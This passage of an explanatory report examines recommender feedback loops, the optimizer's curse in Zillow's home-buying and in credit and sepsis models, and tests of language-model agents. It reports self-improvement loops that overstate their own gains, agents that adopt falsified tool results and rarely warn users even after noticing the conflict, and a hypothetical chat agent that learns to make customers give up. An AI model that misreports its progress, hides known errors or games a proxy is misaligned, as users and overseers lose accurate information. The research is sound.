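*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, seems to contradict the first paper. It added listening histories from the music site Last.fm and tested eight recommenders. On the Amazon data, as adoption went from 0% to 100%, the Gini coefficient for the whole market rose from 0.71 to 0.95 with the worst recommender. On Last.fm, where listeners had over 9,000 artists to choose from, concentration changed much less. But individual diversity fell over time with every recommender on both datasets.

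The two papers describe individual diversity differently because they make different comparisons. Suppose the average coefficient, which is higher when diversity is lower, rises over two years from 0.40 to 0.50 for customers who ignore recommendations and from 0.30 to 0.40 for those who always follow them. The first paper would compare the final figures, 0.50 and 0.40, and associate following recommendations with more diversity. The second would also compare each group's figures over time and find that diversity fell in both.

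Diversity fell along a similar path at every adoption rate tested, including zero, so recommendations can't be the whole cause. Barlacchi and colleagues therefore go too far when they attribute the fall to the feedback loop and call the apparent gain in diversity "illusory". Part of the fall may come from the rule for independent choices, which draws 80% of its options from bestsellers and the customer's own past purchases.

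### Live experiments

Netflix regularly keeps a small share of its subscribers on an old version of its recommender to measure the effect of newer versions. Aridor and colleagues analysed one such test, which ran for 60 days between February and April 2025 and covered 8,559,252 subscribers. One group kept the pre-test version, while the other got every improvement as Netflix released it.

The second group watched slightly fewer of the biggest hits, the opposite of what we would expect if better recommenders concentrated demand. The researchers measured concentration by squaring each title's share of the total and adding up the squares, which gives 1 if everybody watches the same title. Concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. The biggest hits lost share mainly to moderately popular titles, and the least popular half of the catalogue barely gained. Viewing hours rose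 by 0.37%.

The researchers' explanation is that a recommender falls back on hits when it has too little data about a less popular title, and that better algorithms need less data to make a match. This fits the simulation in which the most accurate recommender reduced market-wide diversity the least. But all six researchers worked at Netflix, and the test compares a new recommender with a slightly older one. It can't show what people would have watched without recommendations, or whether years of training on its own results had already narrowed what Netflix recommended.

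A second experiment shows how a brief intervention can affect later recommendations. A Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users asked 28 celebrities to record short messages telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week in 2022, the system ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, until each had received one. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, so one video changed very little of anyone's feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

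Late-night use rose 14.75% during the campaign. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, it was still 3.6% higher than in the other group. The feed had changed too, with more games, anime and sport and less news and fewer books.

Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content, so it had no data that would reveal the mistake. The campaign forced it to explore, users responded, and the recommender learned from their responses. If the message had only persuaded or amused people, its effect should have faded sooner. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers couldn't inspect the recommender's updates. Games' share of recommendations also grew by 3.9% in the following weeks, while celebrity entertainment's grew by only 0.6%, which is odd if the recommender was correcting a shortage of celebrity content. Perhaps it learned mostly from what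 people watched during the extra hours they stayed up.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of retraining. To do that, a platform would have to train one recommender on the results of its own choices and another on data that its choices hadn't influenced, then give each to a random group of users for months. The evidence that repeated retraining alone makes users more alike still comes from simulations, as does the evidence that clicks make tastes more extreme.

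### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy for exposure bias is to show some items at random. Suppose a site fills 10 million slots a day from a catalogue of 5,000 items and gives 1% of the slots to random items. If users click on 10% of normal recommendations and 2% of random ones, the site loses 8,000 of its million daily clicks, or 0.8%, and each item is shown at random about 20 times a day. A site with 10,000 slots a day would lose the same percentage of clicks, but each item would be shown at random only about once every 50 days. Random exposure is therefore much more useful to a large platform than to a small one.

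An algorithm can also aim its exploration at items it knows little about. One of the methods that Jiang and colleagues tested, called *upper confidence bound*, adds a bonus to each item's observed click rate:

score = click rate + √(2 log f(t) / T)

Here T is the number of times the system has shown the item, t is the number of rounds so far, and f(t) is 1 + t(log t)². Take film B, stuck at 8% after 100 showings, and film A, at 10% after about 10,000. B's bonus is 0.52 and A's is 0.05, so B has the higher score and the system shows it again. However, the system also keeps showing items that really are bad, and in a large catalogue this takes a long time.

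*Weighting* corrects the data afterwards, as with the police patrols. In the first example, A's 520 clicks divided by its 52% share of showings and B's 480 divided by its 48% share both come to 1,000. Nobody has to see a worse recommendation, but the estimates become noisy for items the system rarely shows. If B had only 1% of the 10,000 slots, chance could give it 8 clicks or 12, which weighting would turn into 800 or 1,200. Chaney and colleagues tried weighting briefly and found it could make simulated users better off and less alike. They also advise platforms to record, with each piece of data, what the recommender was doing at the time, because weighting requires that information.

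*Held-out users*, like the Netflix group on the old version, show a platform what its changes have done, but they don't correct anything. They get a slightly worse service in the meantime, and engineers have to keep two systems running. The comparison measures all the changes together, so it doesn't show which one was responsible. It also has to last long enough. The sleep campaign's effect on total use took more than six weeks to disappear, so a one-week test would have missed most of that period.

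Training a recommender on its own output can help. In *Can Recommender Systems Teach Themselves?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had recommenders invent extra user histories, then trained new versions on the real and invented data together. The method starts from part of a real user's history and adds one item at a time. After each addition, it checks whether the model still ranks at least one of the user's other real choices highly. If not, it stops extending that history. The new versions made better predictions on four public datasets.

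The paper's theory explains why the check matters. If E is the error after one round, the error after the next is at most

(1 − λ)E₀ + λ[(1 − p)ρE + pE_max]

where E₀ is the error from training on real data alone, λ is the weight on invented data, ρ is how much of the old error survives training on good invented data, p is the share of bad data that gets past the check, and E_max is the largest possible error. Suppose E₀ is 20%, λ is 0.5, ρ is 0.8 and E_max is 100%. If 2% of the invented data are bad, the limit settles at about 18%, which is an improvement. If 5% are bad, it settles just above 20%, and the theory no longer promises any gain.

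The check compares invented histories with users' real choices, so it can detect nonsense. It can't detect exposure bias, because a film that the site never showed a user is also missing from that user's real history.

### Clicks and loans

On cost and speed, recommenders have a huge advantage over lenders:

| | Trial loan | Trial recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | An average loss of $12 at a 16% default risk, or $110 at 30% | One of perhaps 400 videos in a user's day |
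| Time to an answer | Months or years | Seconds |
| What the company measures | Repayment | Clicks, viewing time, likes |
| What it wants to know | Whether the borrower repays | Whether the user values the item |

Fast feedback helps with the errors that trouble lenders most. A lender that wrongly rejects a group might need a year of trial loans to discover the mistake. A large platform can find out in minutes that film B would get as many clicks as film A if it were shown as often, so a platform that never corrects such an error has usually chosen not to test for it.

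Lenders have the advantage in the last two rows of the table. Repayment arrives late, but it is the outcome the lender wants, whereas an immediate click is only a stand-in for the user's interest. Netflix's system learns from plays and ratings because they help predict whether subscribers will stay. The Chinese platform ranks videos by predicted viewing time, likes and shares. Its videos replay until the user swipes, so unless the platform corrects for this, replays that nobody is watching could look like interest.

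More click data can't correct for the difference between clicking on something and being interested in it, because the new data are also clicks. The sleep campaign is the clearest example. If the researchers' explanation is right, recommending something unfamiliar exposed an error that the system then corrected, as advocates of exploration hope. Its predictions of what people would watch probably improved. But the campaign was meant to get people to stop watching, and nothing in the ranking formula measured whether they did.

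Other agents with quick feedback face the same risk. Suppose a customer-service agent uses a model that predicts which reply will end a chat, and the model retrains every night on thousands of chats. The agent will soon be very good at ending chats, but some will end because the customer has given up, and the model will learn to favour replies that cause this. The company could catch the problem by keeping some customers on an older version and counting how many in each group come back with the same complaint within a month. That check takes a month however fast the agent learns, so the company would have to limit how much the agent can change in the meantime.

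A lender could get faster feedback too, by training a model on whether borrowers make their first monthly payment instead of whether they repay the whole loan. The lender would have results within weeks, but the model would favour borrowers who can make one payment, even if they might not repay the whole loan.

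## Do probabilities stay reliable when agents select on them and conditions change?

Feedback, whether fast or slow, shows a company how often its past predictions came true. But an agent picks the cases that look best, so it needs predictions that are reliable for those cases under future conditions. Selecting cases this way can make good forecasts misleading even if conditions stay the same.

### The best of 100 houses

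Suppose an agent forecasts the resale profit on 100 houses and buys the one with the highest forecast. Every house would actually make zero profit. The forecasts are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of $10,000. The highest forecast will average about $25,000 because it is the one with the largest upward error, so the agent will overestimate its profit by that amount on average. With only 10 houses, the average overestimate would be about $15,000.

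Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this problem its name. The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, takes one line. Let V be a house's forecast profit and v its true profit. The agent buys house a, which has the highest forecast, while house b is truly the best. Then

V(a) − v(a) ≥ V(a) − v(b) ≥ V(b) − v(b)

The left-hand inequality holds because no house has a higher true profit than b, and the right-hand inequality holds because no house has a higher forecast than a. The forecast for b is right on average, so the last expression averages zero. The agent's disappointment, V(a) − v(a), therefore averages at least zero.

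More options mean more disappointment, though each extra one adds less:

| Houses compared | Average disappointment, if all are equally good |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0 |
| 2 | $5,600 |
| 4 | $10,300 |
| 10 | $15,400 |
| 100 | $25,100 |

The agent overestimates most when the houses are equally good, because there are no real differences to find. If three houses would really make −$10,000, $0 and $10,000, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the profit on its choice by an average of $5,400. Smith and Winkler's original paper gave the equivalent figure as only $2,200. They published a correction in 2007, which traced the mistake to their simulation and noted that the curse fades more slowly than they had reported as the differences between options grow.

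### Unbiased forecasts and calibrated ones

The curse doesn't quite undermine the view that a calibrated model is enough, because the forecasts in the example are unbiased but very poorly calibrated. They are unbiased because, for a house with any given true profit, they average out to that profit. Calibration requires that houses with a forecast of $25,000 make $25,000 on average, and in the example they make nothing. If the forecasts were calibrated, the agent could pick the highest and get what it expected, on average.

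Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism", amounts to calibrating the forecasts before choosing. Suppose true profits vary around an average of μ with a standard deviation of s, the forecast errors have a standard deviation of e, and both follow a bell curve. The agent replaces each forecast with

μ + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (forecast − μ)

This shrinks every forecast towards the average, and more so when the errors are large compared with the real differences between houses. If all houses are equally good, s is zero and the agent correctly expects to make nothing. If s is $5,000 and e is $10,000, the fraction is 0.2. The highest of 100 forecasts then averages about $28,000, which shrinks to $5,600, the amount that house makes on average.

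Shrinking can also change which house the agent buys. With μ at zero and s at $5,000, a $28,000 forecast with a $10,000 error shrinks to $5,600, but a $15,000 forecast with a $5,000 error shrinks to $7,500.

But s is hard to know. An agent that believes s is $10,000 when it is really $5,000 will shrink the $28,000 only to $14,000, which is still $8,400 too high. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions would come from and suggests a method that doesn't need them. The agent sets a minimum acceptable profit, calculates how many typical errors too high each forecast could be before profit fell below that minimum, and picks the option with the largest number. If the minimum is $5,000, a forecast of $30,000 with a typical error of $15,000 can be too high by 1.7 typical errors. A forecast of $20,000 with a typical error of $5,000 can be too high by three, so the agent picks that option.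 The method gives cautious choices, but it doesn't tell the agent how much profit to expect.

An agent that designs its own options is prone to the optimizer's curse, in which the option it picks tends to look better than it is. Suppose a language-model agent drafts ten versions of a loan with different sizes and terms, forecasts the profit on each, and offers the one with the highest forecast. If the versions are equally good and the forecast errors are independent, with a standard deviation of $50, the chosen version will look about $77 more profitable than it is, on average. That is nearly five times the $16 the lender in the running example expects to make on an applicant with a score of 12%.

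In practice the ten forecasts would share some of their error, since all of them might start from the same 12%. Smith and Winkler point out that shared error reduces the optimizer's curse. An error common to every option can't make one look better than another. But the agent can't avoid that error by choosing a different option, and the error doesn't average out over many purchases.

### Zillow's houses

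The US property website Zillow ran into this problem after it began buying homes directly from their owners in 2018, to renovate and resell. It set its offers using algorithms and in-person evaluations. According to a shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire, the business needed accurate forecasts of what each home would sell for three to six months later. Zillow wanted its average margin on a home to stay within two percentage points either way. The margin fell by about 12 points between the second quarter of 2021 and the fourth, when Zillow expected to lose 5% to 7%. On a $400,000 home, that would turn a gain of about $24,000 into a loss of about the same amount.

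In the third quarter, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. It then decided it had paid too much and wrote down its housing inventory by $304 million. On November 2, Zillow (2021) announced it would close the home-buying programme and lay off about a quarter of its staff, because "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated." By then it was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). The home-buying business lost $881 million before tax over the year.

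Forecast error was only one of the causes, although the story usually serves as a warning about algorithms, and the size of the error on a typical home was probably not the main trouble. Zillow's 2021 annual report, *Form 10-K*, put the median error of the estimates on its website at 7.26% for homes that were not on the market, or about $29,000 on a $400,000 home. The programme had more information than the website, so this is only a guide to scale. If Zillow had made a separate random error of around $30,000 on each of those 9,680 purchases, the errors would have nearly cancelled, leaving the total off by about $3 million. Misjudging the whole market by 5% would have cost $194 million on the same purchases. The shareholder letter describes market-wide errors in both directions, as the pandemic first froze the market and then sent prices up at a record rate.

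Sellers also made a selection, by choosing which offers to accept. The annual report acknowledges that the pricing model might miss local details that the owner knows, such as a home's position on a hill. Suppose half of Zillow's offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low, and owners accept 60% of the high offers but only 20% of the low ones. The offers are right on average, yet Zillow overpays by an average of $10,000 on the homes it buys. Shrinking the forecasts towards the average home wouldn't fix this, because the homes whose owners accept are not average. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues described the problem in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (2020), a year before the collapse. They found that companies of this type kept to markets where homes were easy to price and quick to sell, and argued that making fast offers meant having less information about the home.

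Business choices also contributed. Zillow bought more than three homes for every one it sold, when it lacked the capacity to renovate and resell them quickly. Each delay meant that prices had to be forecast further ahead. The letter also listed reasons for closing the programme that better forecasts wouldn't have changed much, such as that it served too few of Zillow's customers.

Zillow's filings don't divide the loss between these causes. Sellers were presumably just as choosy in the second quarter, when Zillow's margin was well above its target, so their selection alone can't easily explain a 12-point swing, although owners may have noticed the market cooling before the model's estimates reflected it. A market-wide error, multiplied by a very large number of purchases, fits the timing better. In November, Zillow also forecast a further $240 million to $265 million of losses for the fourth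 quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. That forecast was also wrong, because inventory losses turned out lower than expected.

### The same model in a different hospital

Conditions can also change when a model is used in a new place. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, provided US hospitals with a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC of at least 0.76, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. At an alarm setting within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of stays and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so an agent that treated every flagged patient would have been wrong about seven times in eight.

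Those numbers are for the original model. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to tune it to their own patients. Later work at Michigan found that the original model ranked patients much less accurately when researchers counted only the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. Scores from later in a stay could reflect tests and treatments that doctors had ordered because they already suspected sepsis, a problem that can affect tests of other such models too. A model that relies partly on doctors' suspicions will perform worse once an agent replaces the doctors.

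### When the ranking holds and the probabilities don't

The sepsis model ranked patients poorly, but credit models can fail less noticeably. Shoeibi and colleagues tested three types of model trained on LendingClub's 2013 loans on its 2016 loans. All three still ranked borrowers with AUCs between 0.61 and 0.66, so a lender monitoring only the ranking would have seen nothing wrong. But defaults had become more common, and the calibration error was 7 to 8 percentage points.

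Shifting every score by the same constant cut the error to between 0.5 and 2.9 points. Retraining would have gained little more, since models trained on 2016 loans beat the old ones by less than 0.02 in AUC on the same test cases. These results support recalibration.

The constant matters a great deal for an agent that uses a cutoff. If the odds of default rose by the same proportion for everybody, a borrower with an old score of about 9% had a true risk of 14.3%, the break-even point in the running example. Loans to borrowers with old scores between 9% and 14.3% would then have lost money on average, and an agent using the old cutoff would have accepted them as the riskiest borrowers it approved. Any error guarantee based on 2013 loans would no longer have applied either.

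Even with enough new loans to calculate the constant, the lender may not know how much of the rise in defaults is real. The public LendingClub data leave out loans that were still running when the records ended. A 2016 loan had less time to finish than a 2013 one, so the loans that remain in the data could be an unrepresentative mix. Some of the apparent rise in defaults may therefore come from how the dataset was put together, and the data lack the dates and loan terms needed to check.

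Shoeibi and colleagues also tested whether their audit could detect a change in the link between borrowers' features and default by relabelling some loans according to an artificial rule. Changing 1.5% or 4.6% of the labels made too little difference to stand out from the real data. Changing 9.2% made a noticeable difference, but it was clear with only one of the three types of model. The encouraging ranking result therefore rules out a large change in who defaults, but not a modest one. It also comes from only one lender, and other kinds of shift do more damage. For example, when Brom and Weigang moved a text classifier from English to other languages, its cutoff usually missed the accuracy target.

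### Agents that mark their own work

Some language-model systems now try to improve themselves by rewriting their own instructions. They test each rewrite on a small set of questions and keep it if it scores higher. This creates the same problem as in the house-buying example. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures how much it inflates the reported progress.

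In each round of the main experiments, a small Qwen model reviewed four of its mistakes and then wrote four new versions of its instructions. The loop kept the best version if it beat the current one on a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 questions. The researchers separately scored the results on 600 questions that the loop never used.

If a rewrite changes the result on about a tenth of questions, its measured gain on 16 questions has a standard error of √(0.1/16), or about 8 percentage points. A rewrite that really lowers accuracy by 8 points would then still have a 16% chance of looking like an improvement by chance, and when it did, it would appear to add about 4 points. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements.

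With 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on the loop's own test than on the 600 unused questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The problem was not limited to home-made loops. GEPA, an existing tool for improving instructions, gave these results when it had 16 questions to select on:

| Task | Gain on its own questions (points) | Real gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
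| Sorting questions by type | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Sorting bank customers' queries | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School maths | 6.2 | −0.9 |

Hu and Tang found a partial remedy: scoring the starting instructions and the latest ones on 64 questions not used in selection. This took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop normally uses. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as a typical gain. An audit of this size is therefore enough to detect a false claim of a 20-point gain, but confirming a real gain of three points would take a few hundred questions.

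The audit makes the report more accurate but doesn't improve the agent. Stricter rules for accepting rewrites didn't improve the agent either. In complete runs, none of the rules tested beat keeping whichever version scored higher. One possible reason is that a version with a lucky score is hard to beat, so the loop already rejects most later rewrites, including good ones.

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) keep the test set useful by telling the agent only whether each change passed, not its score. They also require stronger evidence as the run goes on, to allow for every sequence of decisions that could have happened. If an agent proposes eight changes a round, with a 5% limit on the chance of ever accepting a false improvement, a change in the first round could pass by winning all 11 of the test cases on which it and the current version differed.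 By the tenth round, after two accepted changes, a change would need to win 30 out of 30 such cases.

In experiments with a system that tuned land-cover classifiers for 200 rounds, up to 20.7% of the changes that other methods accepted were not real improvements, while the new method accepted no such changes. The final classifiers were about as good as those from the best of the other methods, so here too the main benefit was knowing which gains were real.

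A lender whose agent rewrites its own underwriting instructions could do something similar by setting aside a few hundred past loans that the agent never sees. But those loans would cover only applicants the lender approved, and only the economic conditions at the time.

### A downturn, then a recovery nobody sees

These failures can follow one another in a single portfolio. Suppose the lender in the running example approves 1,000 applicants with a predicted default risk of 12%, expecting a profit of $16,000. A downturn begins, 18% default, and the lender loses $26,000 instead, even though the model was calibrated on the previous year's loans.

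The lender retrains the model, which now gives these applicants an accurate score of 18%. That is above the 14.3% cutoff, so the agent rejects the next thousand. Then the economy recovers, and the group's true default rate falls to 10%. Lending to them would now earn $30,000 a year, but the agent makes them no loans, so there is no repayment data to correct the score. The lender's calibration report looks excellent because it covers only borrowers who got loans.

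The lender can get a rough estimate from its safer borrowers. Suppose one group of them defaulted at 7.8% in the downturn and now defaults at 4.1%, so the group's odds of default have roughly halved. If the odds also halved for the rejected applicants, the 18% would become about 10%, and the lender could start lending to them again without a trial. The LendingClub result gives some reason to think that one adjustment can fit most borrowers. But a recovery may reach people with secure jobs first, and the lender can't check that from those people's records alone.

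To check directly, the lender could approve 50 of the rejected applicants at random. If their true default rate is still 18%, the trial loses an average of $1,300. If it has fallen to 10%, the trial earns $1,500. Either figure is small beside $30,000 a year, so the trial is cheap. Unfortunately, it is also weak evidence:

| True default rate | Expected defaults in 50 loans | Chance of 7 or fewer (looks worth lending) | Chance of 8 or more (looks too risky) |
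|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 18% | 9 | 30% | 70% |

Exactly seven defaults would give the lender almost no evidence about which rate applies, because the chance of that result is 11% at the lower rate and 12% at the higher one. Suppose the lender initially puts the chance of a recovery at one in four. A trial with seven or fewer defaults should raise that to about one in two, where lending to the whole group roughly breaks even.

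The lender would need around 200 loans to cut the risk of error to about 5% in both directions. At 50 loans a year, that would take four years, and the default rate may well change again in that time. Making all 200 at once would cost about $5,200 if nothing had improved. For a lender that stands to gain $30,000 a year, the bigger trial is probably the better choice, but the results would still come a year late and reflect conditions in the year the loans ran.

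Running many small trials brings back the optimiser's curse. Suppose the lender has rejected ten groups, all of which still default at 18%, and makes 50 trial loans to each. Luck alone will typically leave the best-looking group with about five defaults, or 10%. If an agent treats 10% as that group's true default rate and makes 1,000 more loans to its members, it will expect to earn $30,000 but will lose $26,000. Another 50 trial loans to that group alone would give the lender a fairer test, with nine defaults on average.

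## Do language-model agents question the predictions they receive?

A lender can spend a year and thousands of dollars on trial loans to learn that the economy has recovered, which a loan officer might learn from the newspaper. Some people hope that a language-model agent, unlike a fixed cutoff, will behave like the loan officer by reading the whole file, noticing that a score of 12% doesn't fit, and overruling it.

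Overruling predictions helps only if the agent corrects more mistakes than it introduces. Suppose a score leads to the right decision for 900 of 1,000 applicants. An agent that reverses half of the 100 wrong decisions and a tenth of the 900 right ones will correct 50 mistakes and introduce 90. A useful test therefore has to measure both how often an agent accepts bad predictions and whether its decisions improve when it rejects a prediction.

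### An agent with a trained model as its tool

The experiment with a graph neural network in *When the Tool Decides* is one of the few in which the tool is itself a trained predictor. The task was to sort research papers, linked by their citations, into 40 subjects. The researchers compared four set-ups:

- an agent that could call the graph model
- an agent that could look up as many as ten linked papers and see the known subjects among them
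- the graph model alone
- an agent with no tool, which saw only the title and abstract

The main agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). This is how often each set-up chose the right subject:

| Linked papers on the same subject | Agent with graph model | Agent with look-up | Graph model alone | Agent with no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
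| Under 30% | 29% | 13% | 30% | 16% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 40% | 44% | 20% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 81% | 71% | 42% |

The agent with the graph model gave the same answer as the graph model 97.6% to 99.2% of the time. In 83% of queries it made exactly one call, to get the predicted subject. It could have made another call for an anomaly score, which the instructions described as higher when the graph model was more likely to be wrong, but it rarely did. The agent was following instructions when it consulted the tools, but nothing told it to adopt the result.

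To estimate how much accuracy this deference lost, the researchers compared the agent that had the graph model with a hypothetical perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever any of the three agents found it. The selector would have been more accurate by 12, 18 and 22 percentage points in the three rows of the table. These gaps overstate what the agent did wrong, because it couldn't get some of those answers without the look-up tool and because the selector chooses with hindsight. When the researchers tried to predict which answer to trust from four standard signs of uncertainty, such as the graph model's confidence and how far the linked papers' subjects agreed, they recovered only a sixth to a third of the gap, or about three to six points of accuracy. On a second dataset, of Wikipedia articles, they recovered about an eighth. The anomaly score was not one of the four signs,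 so it is still unclear whether reading it would have helped.

Deferring was usually sensible, because the agent was much worse than the graph model when it worked from the text alone. Two other small models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, matched the graph model less often, 53% and 60% of the time. They got 32% and 36% of the papers right, compared with 49% for the graph model.

The near-total deference is still a problem for anyone who relies on the agent for a second opinion. If a bank used such an agent to review its credit model's scores before making loans, it would be paying for a review that almost always accepted the score.

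### When the tool returns something false

In the citation experiment, the tool was honest and usually better than the agent. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested the opposite case by secretly altering what tools returned. They used 14 models and three tools:

- *Web search.* They rewrote search results to support a plausible wrong answer, for example by naming a former German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, as the current one.
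- *A second language model.* It summarised documents for the agent, and the researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one.
- *A code tool.* It did arithmetic, and the researchers multiplied or divided each result by a factor between 1.01 and 2. They also reversed the sign half the time.

They measured how often the false content appeared in the agent's final answer, both overall and on the items the same model got right without a tool.

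| Tool | Model's accuracy without the tool | Adopted the false content | Adopted it on items the model got right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Some of this is reasonable, because a model's training data can't show who took office after its training ended. A model should generally rely on a search engine for recent events, and the models did adopt more false answers about fast-changing facts. But the altered search results also displaced more than half of the correct answers about facts that never change. All 14 models initially named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results. When those results gave an absurd answer, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, the models adopted it about one time in eight.

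Stronger models also adopted false answers. The researchers gave a subset of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, and each adopted roughly half of the false answers. On questions it had answered correctly without searching, each model still adopted between 33.3% and 40.0% of them.

The code results are the most relevant to a lender, because the tool returns a number and the agent has to decide whether to believe it. The models often noticed the error but failed to act on it. When two Qwen3 reasoning models passed on a false result, their written reasoning had mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and contained the correct number 64% to 73% of the time. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the answers with false content included a warning to the user. In three models, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to distinguish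 false code results from correct ones almost perfectly.

In a comparison of six models, the models also adopted false results far more often when they called the code tool themselves (40.2%) than when the user supplied the same output (1.8%). The two conditions also differed in the agent's access to tools and in the structure of the conversation, so the source of the number may not explain the whole gap. Still, a lender that tests an agent by pasting scores into a prompt could badly underestimate how much the agent will rely on the same scores when it calls the credit model itself.

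### Instructions and labels

The cheapest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Yang and colleagues tried three extra instructions on the same six models. These are the shares of false content that the agents adopted:

| Extra instruction | Web search | Summaries | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare results with what you know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Check conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
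| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

The instruction to compare worked best for search and summaries, but it also made the agents doubt correct results. With correct search results, their accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. On the generous assumption that every false answer avoided becomes a right one, the instruction adds 7.8 points when the search result is false and loses 3.3 points when it is true. It therefore raises overall accuracy only if at least 30% of search results are false, an error rate few lenders would accept in a credit model.

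Telling the agent to check results had almost no effect on accuracy when the results were correct, so it is the better default, although it requires extra calls. In lending, a second call to the same credit model would return the same 12%, so the agent would have to check the score against something else, such as bank statements or recent default rates.

Labelling the tool's reliability helped only slightly. The researchers attached reliability labels to false search results and told the agents to consider the labels. Adoption of the false results was 74.9% when the label was "High" and 70.3% when it was "Low". With numerical labels, it was 73.7% at a reliability of 0.95 and 71.5% at 0.10. A source that is right one time in ten should have very little influence, but the agents relied on it almost as much as on one that is right 19 times in 20.

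That result weakens the case for giving agents a range with each score. A language-model agent that receives "12%, but possibly 6% to 18%" may act as if it had received only "12%". It would be safer to handle the range in ordinary code, for example by sending every applicant whose range includes the cutoff to a human reviewer, whatever the language model recommends.

Further training hasn't solved the problem either. Of the standard methods the researchers tried, rewarding models for resisting false results was the most consistent. At most, it cut adoption of false results by 4.7 points, in a model that also lost 1.7 points of accuracy when given true results.

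### Why bigger models can defer both more and less

The two experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether better models are more sceptical. In *When the Tool Decides*, agreement with the graph model rose from 60% for an agent with 1.5 billion parameters to 97% for one with 3 billion and 98% for one with 7 billion. In the experiments with falsified tools, larger models generally adopted fewer errors. For example, the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 adopted 66% of false search answers, against 79% for the 12-billion version. There were exceptions, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose larger version adopted slightly more false code results than the smaller one.

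The citation experiment used much smaller models, which is part of the explanation. The 1.5-billion-parameter agent disagreed with the graph model mainly because it made mistakes, and its accuracy was 12 to 28 points lower. The rise to 97% shows a model becoming competent enough to use the tool.

Whether an agent questions a prediction also depends on whether it has information that could contradict the tool. A larger model has more factual knowledge and does arithmetic better, so it is better able to check a search result or a sum. General knowledge helps less in guessing which of 40 subjects a paper belongs to. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that the value of a reference depends on how likely the model is to be right without it. In cases where the model would otherwise have been correct, the same class of reference cut accuracy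 from 76% to 22% in one comparison and from 100% to 41% in another. Deciding how far to defer by looking only at the source was not the best approach for any of the nine models.

### A risk score and a case file

If this explanation is right, a larger model should resist a bad risk score when the file contains facts it can understand, and follow the score when the file contains none. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this in *Who Makes the Decision?*, using money-laundering detection. A detection model gives each transaction a risk score, and a language model reads the score and the evidence and decides whether to flag the transaction. The researchers changed only the score, from 0.10 to 0.90.

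Some of the cases were written descriptions of customers' behaviour, with the relevant regulations attached. Others were real Bitcoin transactions, which the public data describe only with anonymous numerical features. The researchers tested the model with the system's original instructions, which told it to match its verdict to the risk level, and with neutral ones that described the score as an uncertain estimate. The table shows how many percentage points the share of flagged cases rose when the score was raised, where 100 means the verdict depended only on the score.

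| Model | Written cases, original instructions | Written cases, neutral instructions | Bitcoin, original instructions | Bitcoin, neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 48 | 100 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

In the written cases, the larger models relied on the score much less, and the neutral instructions helped every model. With the Bitcoin transactions and the original instructions, every model followed the score every time. Qwen2.5 14B has a zero in the last column because it never flagged anything under that column's instructions, so the zero isn't a sign of good judgement.

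In the Bitcoin data, the models had little usable evidence besides the score. When the researchers removed the score, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 89% of the illicit transactions and 87% of the legal ones, so it could barely tell them apart. As Chaughule and colleagues say, it isn't irrational to defer to a reasonably good detector when the evidence is unreadable. Deference is harder to justify in the written cases where the facts plainly contradicted the score. In those cases, Llama 3.1 8B with the original instructions followed the wrong score 96% of the time, while Llama 3.1 70B did so 16% of the time.

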